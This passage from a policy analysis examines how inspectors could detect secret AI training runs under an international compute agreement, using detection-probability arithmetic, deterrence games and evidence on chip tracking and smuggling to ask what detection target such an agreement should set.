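| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A stricter limit is harder to verify because a state can break it with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. A state needs close to 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year, but it can break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month with only 1,000.

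*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the deadline for detection at the point where the state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. For a training run, that point probably comes by the end of the run, when the state has a finished model it can copy and move elsewhere. The inspector would then have the length of the run, plus the time the state spends preparing for it, to detect the cheating.

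The effort spent on concealment is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A data centre that a company built openly has permits, suppliers and a public address. A state that wants to hide one can buy the chips through front companies and disguise the cooling equipment, so a search method that finds every ordinary data centre may still miss a hidden one.

### Combining separate chances of detection

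If several independent methods cover the same path, with separate chances p₁, p₂ and so on of detecting cheating, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. The same formula combines the chances of detection at successive steps of a nuclear acquisition path. Baker and colleagues' paper describes six layers that are meant to combine in this way, and calls them "largely independent". They are security features built into the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

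Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 0.3 chance of exposing a violation. If all six are independent, p is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 0.88, which deters a state with a gain ratio of up to 7.5. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies may depend on the same few people who know about the violation. If those three layers succeed or fail together, they count as one, and p falls to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. If a single security flaw could also defeat all the chip features and devices, they count as one layer too. Then p is only 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and the highest gain ratio deterred is about 1.

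Detection probabilities on different paths do not add up this way, because the state chooses which path to take. If p is 0.9 at declared data centres and 0.4 at secret ones, the state will use a secret one and face 0.4. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would deter nobody, and no violator faces the average of 0.65. The detection probability of the whole system is therefore the lowest probability on any path.

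This weakest-path rule assumes that the state can use either path, knows which one is weaker, and would gain and lose the same on both. The last assumption is doubtful, because a secret data centre is slower and more expensive to set up. The inspector should then compare each path with its own threshold, as with the nuclear acquisition paths. If a successful violation is worth four times the penalty at a declared site but only as much as the penalty at a secret one, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.5. If the detection probability is 0.9 at the declared site and 0.4 at the secret one, the state expects to gain from cheating only at the secret site, and the inspector can deter it by raising the detection probability there to 0.5.

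A state can also split one training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Splitting makes each site harder to find but gives the inspector more sites to find. If one site with 100,000 chips has a 0.6 chance of being found, ten sites of 10,000 are safer for the state only if the chance for each is below about 0.09. The limit is lower still if finding one site leads inspectors to the others.

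### Detection over several years

If the inspector has a chance h of detecting a violation each year, and the years are independent, a violation that lasts T years is detected with probability

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h is 0.2, this comes to 0.67 after five years. That figure could be far too high if some sites are much better hidden than others, or if a site is easier to find while the state is building it than when it is running. The table shows an invented example of each.

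| Years | Independent chance of 0.2 every year | Half of sites impossible to find, the rest 0.4 a year | 0.4 in the year of construction, then 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the middle column, the average chance of discovery in the first year is also 0.2. But inspectors find the badly hidden sites early, so most of the remaining sites are ones they cannot find. A site that has gone undiscovered for three years has an 82 per cent chance of being one they cannot find, so its chance of discovery in the fourth year is only about 7 per cent. The total chance of discovery cannot rise above 0.5, however long inspections continue, unless the inspectors' methods improve.

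The last column fits a site that is noticeable mainly while people are building and supplying it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether thermal, acoustic and visual surveillance could find an extreme example, clusters of chips on the seabed. The state would need ships to install and repair such a cluster, and an inspector could look for those voyages.

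The yearly chance of detection can also rise, because each new employee is a potential whistleblower and inspectors may get better instruments. But a long observation period helps only if the violation takes a long time. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and an annual detection chance of 0.2 gives the inspector less than a 2 per cent chance of finding the site in that time. For a run this short, nearly all the detection probability has to come from the months when the state acquires the chips and builds the site.

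### A forbidden run at a declared data centre

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with access could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras, which would show whether chips leave the building. They describe compute accounting as a way to check the work itself. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, a verifier re-runs part of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the state shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

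Inspectors have to account for nearly all of the computing work at a site. If they cannot account for 5 per cent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state has the equivalent of 5,000 H100s to use as it likes, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 58 days.

Re-running work is a form of sampling, so the IAEA's formula for sampling containers of plutonium applies. Suppose a register lists 1,000 equal blocks of work, and a forbidden run takes up 100 of them under false descriptions. Re-running 23 blocks at random gives a 0.9 chance of picking at least one false block. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the state has found a way to make false blocks pass the check. The trick would work on every block, so the detection probability p falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and extra sampling cannot raise it above 0.7. Baker and colleagues list the detection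 of such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

The published assessments of these methods are expert judgements about whether they could work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research advances substantially. When they wrote in 2025, many of the technologies did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. The personnel-based layers need less preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

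Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from measurements such as power consumption if a state is trying to deceive the inspector. They are more hopeful about limiting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. They also think developers could take less than two years to design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor that can be fitted to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building a data centre that both sides have verified.

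Other work is still at the proposal stage. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a draft design for adversaries to monitor each other's data centres, and notes that many parts of the design need extensive work.

The summaries of *Six Layers* and of Scher and Thiergart's report describe methods, obstacles and research needs, but give no probability of detecting a forbidden run. An analyst who assigns this path a detection probability of 0.9 in an inspection game is therefore making an assumption about equipment that developers have yet to prove.

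Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitoring leaves too much doubt, inspectors can use a cruder method and have the chips switched off, then check that they stay off. A state could hardly train a model on chips that inspectors know are unpowered, so p could be high even with simple instruments. But the chips would also do none of their permitted work, and a state may refuse to sign an agreement on such terms.

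### A run at a secret data centre

Switching off declared chips does not affect chips that inspectors have never seen. For finding those, the best measured result in *How to Catch a GPU* comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

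Four missed sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that could find half of them would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. But there is a physical reason to expect detection to drop sharply as sites get smaller, which is that their cooling equipment becomes less conspicuous. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW data centre, with about 100 H100-equivalents, fits inside a 12-metre container.

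Inspectors looking for small sites also have many more buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest sites. If a search method wrongly flags 1 per cent of buildings, checking a million of them produces 10,000 false leads.

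Clymer's result concerns data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They give no probability for either size. They also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, that active concealment has not been studied enough, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

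Researchers have ranked other ways of looking for secret projects without measuring how likely they are to work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 verification mechanisms, some for covert projects, and orders them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. The ranking can help an inspectorate decide what to develop first, but a highly ranked method could still have a low chance of detecting cheating.

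### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips also remain traceable if a state spreads its secret computing over many small sites.

Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it was looking only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million, or roughly 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

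The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a smaller share in the research behind *Plan A*, its 2026 scenario of joint American and Chinese control over AI chips. According to a comment quoting the estimate on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group sees an 80 per cent chance that the most China could acquire without leaving unambiguous evidence is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal.

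Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the same work as an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That figure is a share of chips, not the probability of detecting a violation. If a state could be sure of hiding the other 1.5 per cent, the chance of detecting its violation would be zero, even if inspectors found all its other chips.

The 80 per cent range can give a rough detection probability, p. If the range leaves a 10 per cent chance on either side, a state that needs 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power has about a 10 per cent chance of getting it without exposure, so p is about 0.9. For a state that needs only 0.1 per cent, p is about 0.1. These probabilities reflect the forecasters' uncertainty. A state that knows how good its own concealment is could work out how much it can hide and stop there, and would then face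 a much lower risk than either figure.

Even a small share could be enough for a forbidden run. The commenter gives the median estimate of a secret project's computing power as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If these worked together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 19 days. A reply says this figure does not account for detection, but the quoted sentence already excludes diversions that produce unambiguous evidence, so it is unclear how much of the risk of discovery the estimate includes. The post reports substantial uncertainty and different intuitions within the team.

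Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how well people can hide chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of 660,000, were smuggled into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000. About 45 per cent of the smuggled computing power therefore left a public trace if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth did if the highest is right.

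Trade records alone have revealed far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade and company data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Chinese universities and research institutions paid about $30,000 a chip in separate purchases that C4ADS documented. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held only about 440 chips.

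The smuggling figures are a poor guide to p under an agreement. Investigators often learned of the chips after they had arrived, which might be too late to stop a training run, but they also lacked the access that treaty inspectors would have. The share of chips that leave a trace can also be very different from the chance that an inspector learns of any smuggling. If a state brought in its chips in ten equal consignments, each with an independent 45 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be over 99 per cent, but on average 55 per cent of the chips would stay hidden. Even after discovering the cheating, the inspector might not know where the remaining chips were or be able to stop the run.

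## What detection target should an AI compute agreement set?

The detection target depends on the gain ratio, but nobody has measured what a state would gain from a secret training run or lose if caught. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead uses a game with invented payoffs. The gain ratio follows from those payoffs, and changing them shows which judgements matter most.

### What a secret run would be worth

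In the game, two rival countries agree to pause work on more capable AI. Each then either keeps to the pause or secretly carries on. If one cheats and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme and the two end up in a race. A country's payoff is

- 2.5 if both keep to the pause,
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it,
- 1.0 if both race,
- 0.6 if it keeps to the pause while the other gets away with cheating.

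An undetected violation therefore gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and a detected one loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The gain ratio is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47, and the deterrence threshold is about 0.32.

Each of these payoffs is a country's chance of surviving an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what it would have if it survived, minus the burden of developing AI or pausing. Survival is worth 1. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets away with cheating and takes it all. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. A successful cheat has an 80 per cent chance of survival, so it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

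Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The table uses other values in the same formulas to show what would make a country harder to deter.

| The country's view | Gain from an undetected violation | Loss from a detected one | Gain ratio | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Control is worth 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
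| AI carries no risk of catastrophe | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| No risk, and control is worth 8 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.85 |

When the agreement collapses, a country that sees no danger in a race loses only the 0.6 it was saving on development. That makes it harder to deter than a country that wants control twice as much but fears a catastrophe. To judge a rival's type, an inspector therefore needs to know how dangerous the rival thinks AI is, as well as how ambitious it is. Evidence that persuades a sceptical government of the danger could deter cheating as much as a large improvement in detection.

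However, fear of a catastrophe can make the penalty less credible. Gan repeats the analysis with the risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing. Its rival can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes credible after about six months, so the response probability r is zero until then.

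States could also respond with sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses MAIM, a strategy in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the project. Losing a data centre would add to b, the loss from a detected violation. But a state can attack only a site it has located, and if the rival has already copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the chips does not remove the gain.

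The terms of the agreement affect d, the gain from an undetected violation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look for the kind of agreement under which defecting first would add least to a state's chance of winning the race. They expect agreements with verification to do well, because verification makes it hard for a defector to build a large lead.

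### How faster progress changes the gain

A lead is worth more when progress is fast. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, so the second half of this progress takes only about three months. A three-month lead is therefore worth far more near the end of the period than at the beginning.

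Faster progress also leaves less time to impose a penalty. In Gan's example, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months. After two years, the lagging country is still as far behind as before, but it would now need only 5.7 months to catch up through a secret programme. There is also less time to impose a penalty when the rivals are closer in computing power. If the lagging country had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

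These figures overstate the danger if a temporary lead is worth little. Gan counts a violation as successful once the lagging country overtakes the paused leader. But in the same model, a leader that restarts after a full 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first. If only that milestone mattered, the violation would not be decisive.

Better algorithms shrink the run that inspectors have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so that an agreement must keep lowering its limits. They leave open how fast this will happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement falls to a third of its previous level every year. A violation that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years. The site would shrink from about 10 MW to about 1 MW, a size that satellite searches have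 so far missed.

Some violations may not involve a training run. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a model can gain new capabilities by doing more computation when it answers a question. A treaty that counts only training would miss this, so a detection target may have to include how states use finished models when it defines the size of a violation.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to limit the gain from cheating by holding back algorithms while allowing computing power to grow. According to a reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the reason is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects, so a secret project falls behind if the declared ones have vastly more chips. The post also reports Tom Davidson's objection that the plan would pile up "dry tinder", computing power that states could quickly redirect to AI research if the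 agreement broke down. In Gan's game, such a stockpile would make a race more dangerous. That raises the loss for a violator that fears a catastrophe, but the stockpile also gives a state more to gain by leaving the agreement openly.

### A violation that takes two years

Suppose a secret project needs two years to build a site and train a model, and each year carries the same, independent chance of discovery. For the total detection probability to be p, the yearly chance must be 1 − √(1 − p).

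| Gain ratio | Total detection needed | Yearly chance needed | Yearly chance if states punish 90% of detected violations | Yearly chance if a response takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 55% | 67% | 66% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 68% | 100% | 78% |

If states punish only 90 per cent of the violations they detect, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain, the total detection probability needed rises to 0.89 in the middle row. In the bottom row it rises to 1, so inspectors would have to be certain of finding the project.

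The last column assumes certain punishment but counts only the first 18 months, because a discovery after that would come too late to stop the project. In the middle row, a six-month delay increases the inspection needed by about as much as a one-in-ten chance of no response. Governments that agree in advance how they will respond can therefore manage with a good deal less inspection.

A quicker project is much harder to deter. If it took six months instead of two years, inspectors would need a detection rate high enough to find 96 per cent of year-long projects to reach a total detection probability of 0.80. If half of all secret sites were so well hidden that inspectors could never find them, as in an earlier example, the total could not exceed 0.5, however high the yearly detection rate for the rest.

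A detection target of 0.20 looks achievable, given the evidence about large data centres and smuggled chips. A target of 0.80 would require inspectors to find more than half of all concealed projects every year, and no published test has shown that anyone can do this.

### Two governments and one rival

Suppose two allied governments are planning a joint inspectorate to monitor a third state. They agree about the instruments, the costs and the harm a violation would do. They also agree that the third state's gain ratio is either 0.25 or 4. They disagree only about the chance of the higher ratio, which one government puts at 10 per cent and the other at 40.

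With the losses from the earlier two-type example, a government should raise its target from 0.2 to 0.8 when that chance exceeds about 21 per cent. The table gives each government's expected loss.

| Chance of the high-gain type | Target of 0.2 | Target of 0.5 | Target of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| 40% | 39.6 | 39.0 | 24.0 |

The first government accepts a detection target of 0.2, and the second demands 0.8. As in the earlier example, a compromise at 0.5 would serve neither. The first government would be worse off by 6.6 than at its preferred target, and the second would be barely better off than at 0.2.

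The two governments could do better with a side payment. Moving the target from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the first government's loss by 9.6 and lowers the second's by 15.6, by their own estimates. If these losses are in money, the second government can offer to pay the first 12 to accept the stricter target, and both will think they have gained. They might also find that they had underestimated the harm from an undetected violation. If that harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the cutoff falls to 2 per cent and both governments want 0.8, whatever they think of the rival.

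A similar gap helped to defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. If each inspection had the one-in-five chance of success used earlier, three would have given a detection probability of 0.49 and seven 0.79. Three inspections would then deter a gain ratio of about 1, and seven a ratio of almost 4. Daley describes both inspection numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

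Better instruments would not settle a dispute like the one in the example, because the two governments already agree about the instruments. Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden, with an agreed list of ways to cheat and independent replication. Such tests would give both governments a common estimate of p, but no information about the rival's gain ratio. They would also make it harder for opponents of a treaty to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless.

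### When the rival cheats out of fear

Scholars of international relations distinguish two reasons why a state might arm. In the deterrence model, it arms to gain an advantage and will do so unless others stop it. In the spiral model, associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis, it arms because it fears that others are arming, and its precautions then frighten them. The gain from a secret AI programme can likewise come from winning an advantage or from guarding against a rival's programme, and Gan's payoffs make it possible to separate the two.

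Let s be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the other country is already cheating. Let p′ be the chance that the rival would find this out in time. If the rival complies, it gets 2.5 when the other country is honest. When the other is cheating, it gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it does not. If the rival cheats, it gets 1.0 when both are cheating. Against an honest country, it gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it and 3.2 if they do not. Setting the two averages equal gives the detection probability needed to deter the rival:

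p = [0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − p′) × s/(1 − s)]/2.2.

The 0.7 is the gain from taking advantage of an honest partner. The 0.4 is the difference between racing and being left behind, so the second term measures the rival's fear of being left behind. That term is zero if the rival trusts the other country completely or is certain to catch it cheating.

| Rival's belief that the other country is cheating | Detection needed if the rival cannot inspect | Detection needed if the rival's own inspections work 80% of the time |
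|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | Impossible | 0.46 |

A government facing a rival in the third row could try to raise its chance of detecting cheating to 0.86, or it could open its own data centres to inspection, which would lower the requirement to 0.43. Even certain detection would not deter a rival that is 80 per cent sure of being cheated, so in that case only opening the data centres works. As s approaches 1, the required detection probability rises above any level inspectors could reach unless p′ is also 1. This fits Gan's finding that a race between the two countries remains a possible equilibrium even with monitoring.

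Reciprocal inspection does not reduce the first part of the gain, so opening a government's data centres to a rival that trusts it and wants to exploit it does not make that rival less tempted to cheat. Deterring such a rival takes a detection probability of 0.32 in both columns, and a higher one if the rival cares more about control or less about catastrophe, as the earlier table shows.

A government that cannot tell which model fits its rival should still offer reciprocal inspection, provided that the inspections reveal nothing the rival can use. The offer removes a motive for cheating if the rival is afraid, and otherwise leaves the threshold unchanged. Whether the rival accepts is weak evidence of its type, because a frightened state would accept for reassurance and an ambitious one might accept for the chance to spy.

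### How much inspection a state will accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that mistrust alone cannot explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. A state can prove its compliance by letting others monitor it, and with enough monitoring neither side has to trust the other. In their view, the main obstacle is that monitoring also reveals information the other side could use in a war.

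In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement must meet what they call the transparency and security requirements. Transparency requires monitoring good enough that the first state would not expect to get away with cheating. Security requires that monitoring reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. The transparency requirement sets a minimum detection probability and the security requirement sets a maximum, so no agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

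The minimum depends on how quickly a secret programme can succeed. Suppose each attempt costs the state 1 and succeeds within a short period with probability λ. Success would be worth 60 more than being punished, and the most the other side can offer for compliance is worth 20. If the attempt fails, inspectors detect it with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterrence becomes

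20 × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ 60λ − 1.

Inspectors need to detect about 17 per cent of failed attempts when λ is 0.1, and 44 per cent when λ is 0.2 and everything else is unchanged. Faster AI progress would therefore raise the minimum. It would also tend to lower the maximum, because a state that can succeed quickly has more to gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly.

Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow the regime. Because of this obstruction, the inspections never reassured other governments, and that contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which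 spies could count without inspections, but failed to limit their armies or air forces.

How intrusive it is to inspect data centres depends on what the agreement limits. An agreement that limited only the number or size of large data centres would resemble the limits on warships, since satellites can see the buildings. Checking what the chips inside are computing is more intrusive. As Daley explains, the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who examined its chips, network traffic and workloads could learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

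States could find searches for secret sites even harder to accept, because a site might be hidden on a military base. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst in such places, where inspectors looking for one secret would come across others. Even with excellent instruments, an inspectorate may therefore be able to reach a high detection probability at declared data centres but only a low one elsewhere.

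Baker and colleagues think that technology can ease the conflict at declared sites. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices, and a small computing cluster secured by both would analyse the data from them. Inspectors would learn whether the declared work matched the recorded work without seeing the model, its data or its code. If this worked, the security requirement would allow a higher detection probability. But it relies on monitoring devices and chip features that Baker and colleagues expect states to circumvent until research advances.

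Daley doubts that better technology will always leave more room for agreement. Compliance data that looks innocent, such as when chips are idle or fail, can reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments, and better AI makes this easier to infer. A state must also consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems. It may therefore provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

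The cost of monitoring may also limit the target. Coe and Vaynman count the secrets that inspections reveal but ignore inspection budgets as negligible beside the cost of arming. Gan counts the cost of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals. In Gan's game, a country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is its gain from keeping the agreement. At the assumed cost, that buys a detection probability of at most 0.49 over the first 12 months. Reaching 0.8 would cost 3.6, so both countries would prefer to race. A target of 0.8 becomes affordable only if monitoring costs fall by almost 60 per cent. A country that saw no danger in AI would be willing to pay even less, although it needs the closest monitoring.

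### Fixed, belief-based and tightening targets

A fixed target is the easiest to negotiate and defend. The parties might agree that inspectors should have a 0.8 chance of detecting a forbidden run of a stated size. Like the IAEA's planning levels, such a target requires no public statement about anyone's intentions. But if the parties fix a yearly rate of detection and the time left to respond keeps shrinking, deterrence weakens even though the inspectors work as hard as before.

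The table shows this with Gan's response times. In the third column, monitoring stays at the level that just deters the lagging country at the start of the pause. The last column gives the yearly chance of detection that would keep deterring it.

| Months into the pause | Months the other side has to respond | Detection probability with fixed monitoring | Yearly chance needed to keep it at 0.32 |
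|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.28 | 36% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 55% |

After two years, the fixed system deters cheating only up to a gain ratio of 0.2, down from 0.47. Requiring detection within one year would also fail. A country that started cheating in month 12 would catch up 8.6 months later, so inspectors who found the programme after ten months would meet the standard but be too late.

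A detection target based on beliefs about a rival's gains from cheating could save money when the rival is probably easy to deter. But a small change in those beliefs can move the best target from 0.2 to 0.8, and governments may revise them whenever a leader changes or an intelligence report arrives. Inspectors cannot quadruple their detection probability that quickly. The evidence for revising beliefs is also poor, since a clean record under strict inspection does not show how a state would behave under lax inspection. Beliefs are more useful for choosing the initial target, when the parties still have time to build the inspection system, than for adjusting the target from year to year.

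A target that tightens as computing power grows would keep up with the shrinking response time. The parties could tie it to the total number of chips, which inspectors would be counting anyway, so that nobody has to argue about motives each time the target tightens. The size of violation that inspectors must be able to detect would need its own schedule, because better algorithms would make smaller runs dangerous.

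Tightening costs more each year, and eventually more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, the two countries stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months. The date moves with several things they can influence:

- A delay of one month in restarting after a violation brings it forward to month 14.8, and a delay of two months to month 10.9.
- A commitment by both countries to the same safety research, which makes the pause more valuable, extends it to month 25.5.
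- Monitoring at half the cost extends it to month 31.8.

If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the date would move up to month 10.9. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary of the plan, reports a more generous assumption, that states will have about ten years before anyone can build up computing power that others cannot track. The two periods measure different things, but both imply that an agreement should set a date by which the parties either improve monitoring or end the restriction in an orderly way.

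On this evidence, the best target is a probability of detection within the time left to respond, with that time recalculated at fixed review dates. The probability could stay constant, but keeping it at 0.8 in Gan's example would require a yearly chance of detection of 80 per cent at the start and 97 per cent after two years. That may be more than any inspectorate can deliver or any government will fund. If so, the parties would do better to reduce the gain ratio, through reciprocal inspection or a quicker and more certain response, than to set a target they cannot meet.

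Deterrence may also be too low a standard. At Gan's threshold of 0.32, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government worried that a rival may be impossible to deter, or may misjudge its chances, will want a higher target than the gain ratio alone requires.

### What governments have put forward

Current proposals give numbers for the size of a violation but not for how likely inspectors should be to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit computing power, including by banning large training runs. One of the four would also forbid further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations and monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's own standard of success is that no hidden site above the limit should remain unknown. Daley asks how likely a system must be to detect an undeclared run, and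 how quickly it must do so, but leaves the answer to governments.

The United States and China have not reached that stage. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry described the same two steps. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these accounts mentions a limit on computing power, an inspection or a detection target.

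Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a way of reporting incidents, not a broader system of control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, close rivals also have the least time to respond to cheating.

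IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for managing rapid progress in AI. A modest first step would be the agreement that Daley analyses, under which states declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them but remain free to carry them out. A state that hid a run would gain only surprise, because it could have trained the same model openly. The gain ratio should therefore be lower than under a ban, and a lower detection probability might be enough to deter cheating. Daley adds that a state would have little reason to give such warnings if it expected a large enough lead to bring a lasting monopoly. Surprise would then be worth a great deal, and deterrence would again require a higher detection probability.
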